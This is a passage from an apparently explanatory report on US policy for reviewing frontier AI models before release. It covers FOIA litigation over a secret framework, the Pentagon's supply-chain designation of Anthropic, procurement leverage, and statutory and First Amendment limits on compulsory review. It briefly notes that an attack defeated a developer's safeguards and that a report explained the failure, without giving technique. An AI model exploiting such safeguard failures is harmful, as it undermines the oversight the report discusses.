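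Protect Democracy tried to get the text through the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records unless one of nine exemptions applies. According to its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), it asked four agencies on August 7 for the text, the participants and the legal basis. ONCD replied that it would need more than 20 days because of "limited resources". Protect Democracy sued on September 1.

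The first response contained 132 pages, nearly all blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, learned little from them except that science adviser Michael Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the US chief technology officer, had taken part in the discussions. In mid-September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of records, including the framework itself and documents identifying the trusted partners.

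On October 30 ONCD refused to release any of the records it had found. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes ONCD's letter and the accompanying index, which cover 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated July 31. The index is the best official evidence of what the administration finished, though it gives only a description.

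ONCD cited three exemptions for those seven pages. Exemption 1 protects classified national security information, Exemption 3 protects information that another law keeps confidential, and Exemption 5 mainly protects internal deliberations and legal advice. Exemption 1 is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, which implied that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified part of it since, or the official may have been imprecise. Exemption 5 is also hard to justify, because it generally covers the discussion that leads to a policy, not the policy an agency adopts. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed a separate request, told Mitchell that final decisions like this one were "textbook public records". The administration had also said in August that the framework was complete, which would weaken any argument that it is still changing.

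The index also lists a draft of the executive order dated May 24, three days after Trump called off the first signing. According to Bot Mutiny, it includes discussion of legal authorities between ONCD and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. So government lawyers considered the president's powers before he signed the order, but their conclusions are not public.

Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) contrasts the government's silence with the response to the Hugging Face attack. Within about six weeks of the attack, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and METR and Redwood published their own analysis. Those reports explained why safeguards had failed and what OpenAI planned to change. Independent testers cannot tell whether the federal review checks for the same kind of failure.

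### The autumn releases

By September 9 OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra, which Axios described as the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk. GPT-5.6 Sol had gone through a restricted preview even though it was below that threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 followed in the autumn.

These launches show that the administration has not stopped all frontier releases, but a launch date alone does not show whether officials tested a model, asked for changes or delayed it. Protect Democracy alleges that every new frontier model is an occasion for the secret review, but it does so "on information and belief", meaning that it believes this but lacks direct proof. A White House official told Axios in September that work with the industry on implementing the framework was continuing, which does not establish how many models had been through it.

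### Is this licensing?

Protect Democracy argues that these events together amount to a "secret de facto regulatory regime". It begins with the Anthropic shutdown, which showed what could happen to a company that resisted. Two weeks later, OpenAI accepted limits on its launch without a public order. Officials then approved, or at least received, the names of the first customers, and by August they had finished a set of rules that only selected companies had seen. On this view, companies now need the executive branch's consent, although no statute requires it. BIS chief Jeffrey Kessler's July testimony, which linked the order's path to his agency's power to restrict models, also supports the argument.

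Critics on the right reach a similar conclusion. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that Trump's team was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary and burdensome than anything under Biden. The Cato Institute (2026) warned that the secret framework could become as prescriptive as licensing.

The administration replies first that the order disclaims any licensing requirement, a point the White House stressed when Trump signed it. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI described its limited launch as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's case. OpenAI's models reached the public within two weeks. The framework also leaves out some companies, which can presumably release their products without asking anyone, and no licensing agency would allow that.

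Google's experience also supports the administration's case. On July 21 the company said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Forlini does not report any delay or restriction on customers. If there was none, a company can let officials test a model without waiting for their permission to release it, which is how the testing agreements were supposed to work.

The fact that releases went ahead is limited evidence that companies did not need approval, since licensing agencies also approve many of the applications they receive, and a company still needs a license even if it always gets one. Whether OpenAI needed approval depends on what would have happened if it had launched GPT-5.6 to everyone on June 26. OpenAI said that limiting the launch was the "strongest path to broader availability", which suggests that it expected trouble otherwise. But it could also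 have been worried about its reputation, its government business or a real security problem that officials had pointed out.

The label seems fair for GPT-5.6. OpenAI preferred a broad launch, limited it at the government's request, and launched the model broadly after the White House cleared it. It is much less certain that the label now fits frontier models in general. The two best-documented cases date from June, when the framework was unfinished and officials were improvising. Officials might have moved from improvising to a limited testing program under a published framework, but a secret one might have made the improvisation permanent.

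The strongest evidence of whether the program is voluntary would come from a company that declined review of a covered model or released the model before officials had finished. The program would look voluntary if the company faced no consequences, and more like licensing if officials imposed export controls or cancelled its contracts. No such case is publicly known. Companies may be afraid to refuse, or they may find the tests useful and easy to accommodate.

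Investigators could compare the dates on which each model was ready, entered review, received clearance and went on sale. A company that repeatedly had a finished model waiting for clearance would be acting as if it needed a license. The lists of trusted partners would show whether officials had ever vetoed a customer, and the framework's text would show whether a company has to wait after a bad result. Even the text might not settle the matter, because officials can also apply pressure informally, such as by phone. The senators' question about informal demands is the most useful of their nine because the answer would show whether officials had attached a threat to a request, though not whether such a threat would be lawful.

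## Government purchasing as a source of pressure

The government also buys AI, and it can set conditions on its purchases without a licensing law. In early 2026, a dispute between the defense department and Anthropic showed how far officials would go to get a contract term. The term did not concern pre-release review, but other developers could see the consequences Anthropic faced for refusing it.

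### The dispute over contract terms

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. Its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical way to enforce those limits.

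In the autumn of 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous killing, for which it thought Claude was not reliable enough, and on surveillance, where it thought existing law had not anticipated what AI could do. In January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that all of the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language, and on February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept it. He threatened that if it refused, he would either declare the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradict each other, since the first treats Anthropic as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

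Anthropic refused, and on February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, giving agencies such as the defense department six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and added that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission began cutting off Claude.

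OpenAI accepted an "any lawful use" standard in its own contract. Tillipman (2026), a specialist in procurement law at George Washington University, points out that OpenAI kept control of the cloud service and safety systems through which the military uses its models. That control might constrain the military more in practice than the two written limits Anthropic wanted.

### Two statutes and two rulings

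Hegseth formally designated Anthropic in early March under two separate laws, which sent the dispute to two courts.

Congress passed the first law, now 10 U.S.C. 3252, in 2010 out of concern that global supply chains had left military systems open to attack. It lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems because of a risk that "an adversary may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" them. He must first consult procurement officials, find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress. The law does not let him exclude a supplier from other agencies or forbid contractors to deal with it on unrelated work.

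Judge Rita Lin of the federal district court in Northern California blocked the designation, Hegseth's boycott and Trump's government-wide order on March 26. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim, and her final judgment vacated the designation (Lee, Ramsden and Baptista, 2026). By then the department had conceded that no statute supported the boycott and had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could tamper with models already in military use. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticizing them in public.

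She also found that the department had skipped required steps. Its records did not discuss less intrusive measures. The risk assessment came from Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating the contract, although the rules assign that job to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael also supplied some of the best evidence against the department in an email to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the day after Hegseth signed the designation. Michael wrote about the contract, "I think we are very close here".

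The other law, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges to designations under it go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld this one 2–1 on September 25. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the 2010 law but found the 2018 law broader. In its view, a supplier can be a risk if it might "manipulate" a product so that it stops performing a function, even if the supplier means well. Anthropic could not alter a model it had already delivered, but it shapes every new version through training, and the department will need new versions.

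| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Motive, as the courts read the law | Hostile and covert | Irrelevant |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the department, September 25 |
| Latest known position | Designation vacated; Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected an appeal | Designation in force; Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

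Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought that neighboring words in the 2018 law, such as "sabotage", limited it to deceptive acts. She warned that, under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk a designation of its own. Her concern is reasonable because every developer shapes its models through training, so the majority's definition could cover any that insists on a limit. That definition would be harder to apply to a company that merely declined a pre-release review. The department would have to argue that an untested model might fail or contain something harmful, which is a different risk from the one the court accepted.

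On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably grant the request and noted that it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work, as Huamani (2026) explains in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

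### From voluntary review to condition of sale

Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing requirement. Tillipman argues that the disclaimer may be sincere and still make little difference, because agencies don't need licensing power to decide what to buy. She describes three ways purchasing could make the voluntary review compulsory for companies that want federal business.

Congress could require agencies to buy only reviewed models, which could influence the private market in the same way that Section 508 of the Rehabilitation Act did. Section 508 requires agencies to buy technology that people with disabilities can use. Vendors had to document that their products complied, and other large customers began asking for the same documents. Many vendors found it cheaper to make one accessible product than to maintain separate versions.

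The president could also act through formal purchasing rules. After Trump signed an order against "woke AI", the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) wrote guidance for agencies, which the Energy Department turned into a contract clause. The department treats compliance as "material" to winning a contract and getting paid, and warns that it may terminate the contracts of companies that don't comply. Agencies could turn an order on model review into contract terms in the same way, without a vote in Congress.

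An individual agency could apply this pressure even less formally, by writing participation in the review into one contract. It could make participation a minimum condition or give credit for it when scoring bids. Suppose two developers score 88 and 86 on everything else, and the agency awards five points for having gone through the review. If only the lower-scoring company took part, it wins by 91 to 88. The loser had no obligation to take part, but it probably will next time. Tillipman thinks such an advantage is often more powerful at first than a formal condition, because companies change their behavior before anyone announces a mandate.

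Agencies would have a practical reason to reward participation. Few of them can test a frontier model themselves, and no official wants to have chosen a model that later causes a major breach. In March CAISI agreed to help evaluate models for USAi, a central platform where federal agencies try out and adopt AI.

### The FedRAMP precedent

Tillipman's main precedent is the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, or FedRAMP, which checks the security of cloud services. It began as OMB guidance on how agencies should approve these services. A common baseline saved each agency from repeating the whole security analysis, and authorization soon became a practical requirement for selling cloud services to the government. Congress wrote the program into law with the FedRAMP Authorization Act in December 2022 (Green and Hahm, *Agentic AI in Government Innovation*, 2026). Claude received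 a high-level FedRAMP authorization in June 2025.

Her other example is the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors, which grew out of a 2010 executive order on handling sensitive information and is now a contract clause. Industry opposition narrowed the program and delayed it for years, so this kind of change can be slow and companies can influence it. The two examples show that programs can become mandatory, but not how often that happens.

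FedRAMP differs from the model review in two ways. It has a public baseline, so a company can find out what it has to do, while the review uses a classified threshold and an unpublished framework. FedRAMP also applies only to services the government uses, so a cloud company can sell to everyone else while it waits for federal approval.

A contract clause modeled on FedRAMP would require testing before federal use, which need not delay a public release. The defense department already tests each new version of Claude before approving it for operations. To secure a review before any release, an agency would have to refuse to buy a model that the developer had already released elsewhere without a review. That condition would be much more intrusive, and the agency would lose access to the newest models whenever a developer would not accept it.

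### Reaching companies without a federal contract

Federal requirements can also reach companies that never deal with the government directly. Some clauses "flow down", meaning a contractor has to include them in its subcontracts. The Energy Department's AI clause flows down to subcontractors at every level. Even without such a clause, a contractor that certifies compliance may be liable under the False Claims Act if a supplier's failure makes the certification false, so it has good reason to demand the same promises from its suppliers.

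Suppose a software company sells an agency a tool for processing benefit claims that relies on another company's model. If the contract requires a reviewed model, the software company has to get proof of review from the model's developer or switch to a competitor's model. The developer has signed no agreement with the government, but it will lose a customer if it stays out of the review.

Something similar happened to Anthropic when a partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract switched to a rival model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, which had no part in the Pentagon dispute. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the designation. They were reacting to an unusually broad and hostile order, so an ordinary clause about model testing would probably cause much less alarm. Flow-down also has limits. Procurement rules do not directly cover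 purely commercial deals, so a developer whose customers do no federal work could ignore them.

### The national security memorandum

Trump's June 5 memorandum, published by the White House as *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), demanded that no vendor be able to disable AI that American forces depend on. It applies to the defense department, the intelligence agencies and others that use national security systems. These agencies must enforce the demand "through contractual clauses or other means". They must also ensure that no company materially modifies a system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This closely matches the fears Michael had expressed about Anthropic.

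The memorandum also directs agencies to end contracts, where the law allows, with companies that have repeatedly acted against its policies. This includes contracts on which the company is only a subcontractor. An agency head can grant exceptions of up to one year but must report each one to the White House within 30 days. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects the policies to become contract requirements.

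NSPM-11 does not mention the model review, and declining the review would be a weak reason to end a contract under the memorandum. Its policies cover the AI that national security agencies use, not what companies release to the public. A developer that repeatedly kept its newest models from these agencies might be at more risk of losing a contract, because the memorandum calls for those models to be available to national security staff "without delay".

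Testing could still link NSPM-11 to Executive Order 14409. Under NSPM-11, the defense secretary (acting through the NSA's director) and the director of national intelligence have 120 days to submit standard methods for testing national security AI. If the NSA's director used similar tests to decide which models the executive order covers, a developer that wanted intelligence contracts might have to go through much of the order's review anyway.

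### How much a refusal would cost

Anthropic's $200 million agreement was worth at most $100 million a year. The defense department announced agreements with the same ceiling for Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025. Anthropic told the California court that it could lose "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue if all the restrictions stood. Even $2 billion would be 20 times its agreement's yearly maximum, so most of the pressure came from the threatened loss of other government-related business.

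That estimate comes from Anthropic and assumes a complete ban on business with federal agencies and defense contractors, which the department admits it had no power to impose. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 law, it called the financial risk "relatively contained", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A clause that only required a review would put less money at risk.

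The government's bargaining power also depends on having alternatives. Weeks after Trump said "we don't need it, we don't want it", the NSA and NASA were reportedly starting to use Claude Mythos Preview. An agency that badly wants one company's model will struggle to enforce a condition that the company rejects.

The argument that purchasing will make the review mandatory is still mostly a prediction. In May, some officials wanted to tie the review to government contracts, but Tillipman wrote in June that participation was not required. The Energy Department's clause deals with political bias. According to Ho (2026), in *The Federal Government Wants "Any Lawful" Use of Your AI*, a draft clause that the General Services Administration published in March deals with the government's right to use AI for "any lawful government purpose". Neither clause concerns testing a model before release.

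Companies may respond to the possibility of a contract clause before one exists. Within days of the June order, OpenAI said it would give the government early access to covered models. It is hard to tell how much the prospect of lost sales has influenced developers, because Commerce's export-control letter to Anthropic gave them a separate reason to cooperate.

### What a supplier can challenge

A company bidding for a contract can challenge the published terms, the scoring of its bid or its exclusion, but Tillipman doubts that such a challenge would reach the classified benchmark behind a decision. Section 3252 also restricts court review, although Lawfare argued that the restriction does not protect actions that go beyond the statute. Lin did review the designation under that section, and Anthropic had an injunction 17 days after it sued. But the designation under the 2018 law was still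 in force more than eight months after Hegseth made it, so a company that wins one case quickly can still be shut out.

A developer affected only through a customer's contract would probably have fewer options, because it did not bid and a customer that switches to another model is making a private business decision.

Quiet favoritism is the hardest form of purchasing pressure to challenge. Lin accepted that the department may choose whichever AI vendor it likes, and observed that it could enforce even Hegseth's unlawful boycott by "quietly declining" to give future contracts to companies that ignored it. An agency could do the same to developers that refuse the review, and they might never find out why they lost the contracts.

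## What existing statutes and the Constitution would allow

No scheme so far has formally required a developer to get permission before releasing a model to Americans. Even the June export-control order formally restricted only foreigners' access. A president who wanted a mandatory review without waiting for Congress would need authority from the Constitution or from a statute written for another purpose, and would then have to defend the review against a First Amendment claim.

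### Presidential power without a statute

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to head off a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Courts now mostly use the test in Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion, which makes a president's power depend on what Congress has done:

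- If Congress has authorized an action, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the answer depends heavily on circumstances.
- If Congress has rejected the action, expressly or by implication, he can rely only on powers that the Constitution gives to him and not to Congress.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group. Congress had considered and rejected a general seizure power in 1947, and it had passed narrower laws on taking property, including the Defense Production Act (DPA), whose conditions the government admitted it had not met.

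If a president ordered every frontier developer to wait for the NSA's approval before releasing a model, and cited no statute, he would probably start in what Justice Jackson's *Youngstown* concurrence called the "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Congress has not authorized such a scheme, and its failure to pass a bill is weaker evidence of opposition than a vote against one. Opponents would reply that Congress has already legislated on exports, foreign transactions and defense production, and set limits each time. The president's best argument would be his duty to defend the country, which might persuade a court if a model were already attacking a military network. It is much less convincing as a reason for a standing rule on every new model, since Truman also argued that soldiers in the field needed the steel, and he lost. Just Security expects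 that the courts would quickly stop a permit scheme with no plausible statute behind it.

### Clear authorization for major decisions

Citing an existing statute might not be enough to justify requiring review of AI models before release. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of great economic and political importance must point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court held that the Environmental Protection Agency's power to set the "best system of emission reduction" did not let it force a national shift away from coal.

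Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, have no doubt that an approval scheme for AI models would fall under the major questions doctrine. Private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and the Supreme Court has applied the doctrine to a policy worth about half as much. Mark and Scher also point out that courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024. Because no statute plainly gives an agency authority over the capabilities of AI models in general, they conclude that Congress would have to act.

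*Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026) makes the reach of the major questions doctrine less certain. On February 20 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Trump could not impose tariffs under an emergency-powers statute. Chief Justice John Roberts relied on the doctrine and refused to make an exception for emergencies, quoting Justice Robert Jackson's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". But only two other justices joined that part of his opinion. Three more thought an ordinary reading of the statute was enough to decide the case, and the main dissent would have exempted foreign affairs from the doctrine. Roberts also reasoned that tariffs are taxes, which the Constitution leaves to Congress.

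A president could argue that the major questions doctrine doesn't apply to AI review because the review is a national security measure, though approving a general-purpose product for sale to Americans is mostly domestic regulation. Three of the justices who ruled against the tariffs did so without relying on the doctrine, so a challenger might win even if the Court declined to apply it.

The time rulemaking takes is another obstacle. Mark and Scher count up to 90 days for White House review of a proposed rule, 30 to 60 days for public comment and up to 90 days for review of the final version. At the maximum, a rule proposed on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview would have taken until December 3, not including the time to write it. Agencies can skip public comment for military and foreign affairs functions or for "good cause", and courts accepted the good-cause exception for aviation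 security rules adopted in 2003 in response to the September 11 attacks. Skipping comment on an AI rule would give developers one more ground to sue.

### The power to direct production

Biden used the DPA's survey power to make developers report. Title I of the act goes much further. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, describes what it lets a president do:

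- He can put a defense order ahead of a company's other orders. Agencies do this regularly, including for software.
- He can make a capable company accept and perform a contract.
- He can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on conditions he thinks necessary for national defense. The government rationed aluminum and copper this way during the Korean War but has hardly used the power since.

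A defense order might get the government early access to a model. But Commerce's rules normally let a company reject an order for something it does not supply, and a developer does not yet supply an unreleased model. Commerce can override that default, but a court would then have to decide whether the act covers products a company doesn't ordinarily sell. Some agencies think it does. James Baker, a former military appeals judge whom Rozenshtein cites, argues that Congress should have said so clearly if it meant that. A developer whose trusted partners were already using the model would have a weaker objection.

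Even a valid order for access under the Defense Production Act would not delay a launch, because the NSA and the public can use the same model at the same time, whereas steel sent to a tank factory is no longer available for cars. To hold a model back, the president would need the act's allocation power. Before using that power to control a civilian market, the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its defense needs without seriously disrupting the market. Model weights are hard to call scarce because anyone who has them can copy them.

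Computing power is scarce, and Mark and Scher accept that a generous reading might let the president make cloud providers favor vetted customers or turn others away. That could delay a model's release, but the president would have to justify it by the military's need for the chips, not the model's danger. The renewal bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (2026), as introduced, would also limit any control of civilian distribution to one year, plus up to 180 days if the president reported to Congress that he needed the extra time. A power with those limits could not support a permanent approval scheme.

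In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to make Anthropic adapt Claude to the Pentagon's needs without any safeguards, not to delay a model, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards* (2026). Rozenshtein thinks the legality would depend on the exact demand. If the Pentagon wanted the existing model without Anthropic's contractual limits, it could argue that it was buying the same product on different terms, and the act's broad language on conditions would support that argument. If it wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude, it would be demanding a new product. He compares the retraining demand to the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A magistrate judge in New York refused to order this, but the FBI was relying on a weaker statute.

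The same reasoning would limit a safety review. An official who told a developer to retrain its model to add a safeguard would also be ordering it to make a different product.

Lawfare reported that by the end of that week the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat in favor of the supply-chain-risk designation, so no court examined the threat. Rozenshtein notes that a credible threat may be enough to change a company's behavior. The administration has continued to use other parts of the act. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) lists $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $425 million for coal plants. Because these payments go to willing companies, they are weak evidence that a court would allow compulsion, but they show how broadly Trump interprets "national defense".

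### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets the president investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. The president must first declare an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes largely from abroad. *Learning Resources* ruled out tariffs under the act but left the power to block and prohibit transactions.

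Under IEEPA, a president could probably forbid a developer to serve customers in a particular country and demand records of its foreign business. This would avoid the main weakness of the June order, which depended on treating an answer to a prompt as an export, because IEEPA covers many kinds of dealings. Harvard Law Review notes that the Treasury's sanctions on Russia already extend to some cloud-based services. But IEEPA does not obviously cover an American company's sale to an American. Officials could argue that a foreign shareholder has an interest in the model, but that would put most large companies' domestic business under emergency powers, and the Court has just rejected a very broad reading of the same statute.

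The act also has an exemption, the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from restricting trade in "informational materials" such as books, films and news. According to *Harvard Law Review*, Fable and its outputs arguably qualify. But the Treasury's sanctions rules protect only material that already exists at the time of the transaction, and a model writes its answer after the customer asks. Published weights do exist beforehand, but courts have not decided whether they count as informational materials. The exemption also does not protect certain exports that the government controls for national security or to stop the spread of weapons.

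Trump signed Executive Order 13873 under IEEPA in May 2019 to protect American information technology from foreign adversaries. Under the order's rules, Commerce can prohibit Americans from buying, importing or using technology that poses an unacceptable risk and comes from companies under the control or jurisdiction of countries such as China and Russia. In 2024 Commerce used this power to ban sales of antivirus software made by Kaspersky, a Russian company.

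The order is a poor basis for reviewing American models because it covers technology imported from foreign adversaries. It could apply to the Chinese developers that the voluntary framework leaves out. Commerce might, for example, forbid American companies to host a Chinese model or sell access to it. But the department could not retrieve copies that Americans had already downloaded, and the Berman Amendment might exempt the weights from such restrictions.

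Trump tried this approach against several Chinese apps during his first term. In August 2020, for example, he relied on IEEPA and the emergency declared in Order 13873 to ban transactions with TikTok's Chinese owner. Federal judges in Washington and Pennsylvania blocked the resulting restrictions on the app, partly because of the exemption for informational materials. In 2024, Congress itself passed a law banning TikTok in the United States unless its owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld that law in January 2025.

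### Are weights or outputs speech?

A review authorized by statute could still violate the First Amendment. How much protection a model gets depends on which part of it the government restricts, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these parts.

Training code has the best claim to First Amendment protection, since engineers write it, read it, and use it to exchange ideas. Model weights are harder to call speech. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that they work mainly as instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that people don't write them and can't read them. Both points are persuasive, although researchers do study published weights, and a developer could argue that releasing them is part of a scientific exchange.

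Model outputs look more like speech because people read them. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold 2026) argues that they are speech and that treating them otherwise would let the government decide what answers a model may give. The law professor Peter Salib thinks they aren't protected speech because no protected speaker is communicating anything, but he would still give them the weaker protection that applies to tools for speech, such as loudspeakers. His view explains why a law against unsafe models could stand, but it fits less well when a person uses a model to draft an article. Mark and Scher would protect such an article as the user's own speech.

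If a review restricts speech because of its content, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a rule narrowly tailored to it. If the review restricts what a tool can do and affects speech only incidentally, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires only a substantial interest and a reasonable fit between the rule and that interest. *Lawfare* has published the argument that language models are "pure speech" and that restrictions on them deserve strict scrutiny.

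Whether a mandatory review would survive a constitutional challenge also depends on what it tests. Testing whether a model can break into a network largely concerns what the model does, but testing whether it will explain how to make a biological weapon concerns text, and Mark and Scher expect that filtering such text would face strict scrutiny. They think the government could still win, because in 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching terrorist groups even peaceful skills. The classified benchmark in Executive Order 14409 covers only hacking, so a compulsory version would be easier to defend than a review of everything a model might write.

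The Eighth Circuit may rule on how the First Amendment applies to AI outputs in a case over Minnesota's law on AI "nudification", which Kosseff (2026) discusses in *Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*. The case is about a company's liability for what its system produces, so it may not settle whether the government can license a model in advance.

### Prior restraint and the encryption cases

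Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, official acts that stop speech before it happens. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin did stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information.

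If weights are speech, an outright ban on releasing a model would have to meet something like Stewart's standard. Mark and Scher doubt that a forecast of harm would be enough. The government would have a stronger case if it had seen the model cripple a realistic copy of a power grid, but it would still have to show that releasing the model made such an attack nearly certain.

Courts treat a licensing scheme somewhat more leniently if it has safeguards, which the Supreme Court set out mainly in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. Mark and Scher list clear standards, a prompt decision, access to the courts and a burden on the government to justify a refusal. Courts do not require all of these when a licensing rule does not depend on the content of speech.

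Executive Order 14409 would meet few of the requirements on this list if a president made it compulsory without other changes. The 30-day limit might be prompt enough, but developers cannot read the standard, and the order provides no appeal and puts no burden of proof on officials. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends building these protections into any licensing system, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. That seems wise, because a court that decided weights are speech could strike down an entire system that lacked them.

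The closest precedents concern encryption, which the US government once controlled as a weapon. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper about it. The State Department told him he needed an export license, and he sued. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled 2–1 in his favor. It held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful prior restraint because they gave officials nearly unlimited discretion without firm deadlines or adequate court review.

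The panel stressed that much software is not expressive, and its opinion is not binding because the full Ninth Circuit withdrew it to rehear the case. In January 2000, before the rehearing could take place, the government relaxed its rules and let people post encryption source code online if they notified officials by email.

Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In April 2000, the Sixth Circuit held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code, but that courts should consider what the code can do when they weigh the government's reasons for regulating it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the export licensing rules Junger challenged were lawful.

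Developers could use these cases to defend publishing their training code. The cases help less with weights, which are closer to a program's machine-readable form than to the source code that Bernstein and Junger wanted to share. The Ninth Circuit's objection to unchecked discretion may be more useful to developers. The June letter to Anthropic also left the government's discretion unchecked, because it gave the company no published standard to meet.

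### The cryptographers' voluntary review

The NSA had tried voluntary review of new cryptography before those lawsuits. In the late 1970s academics began to publish strong encryption methods, and the agency worried that foreign governments would adopt them. In 1981 a study group convened by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication. The NSA could ask for changes, but researchers could refuse. One member of the group, the computer scientist George Davida, dissented because he thought the restraints were unnecessary.

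Some researchers took part in the NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers, but the agency had no power over those who did not. In 1989 Xerox agreed to an NSA request not to publish a paper on new ciphers by its researcher Ralph Merkle. Someone who had received a copy for review passed it to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet. The system seems to have faded away as the field grew. Voluntary review of frontier models would be easier, since only a few companies can build them and those companies do not circulate the weights to outside reviewers, but it would have the same problem with a developer that publishes its weights.

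### When a request becomes coercion

Officials may ask or try to persuade a company to do something, but the First Amendment forbids them to suppress speech with threats, even if they never issue an order. In *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), a Rhode Island commission had sent book distributors notices listing titles it considered unfit for young people. In the notices, the commission thanked the distributors for their cooperation and reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions. Police officers then visited to see what the distributors had done. The Supreme Court held that this was informal censorship and said that people do not lightly ignore officials' "thinly veiled threats".

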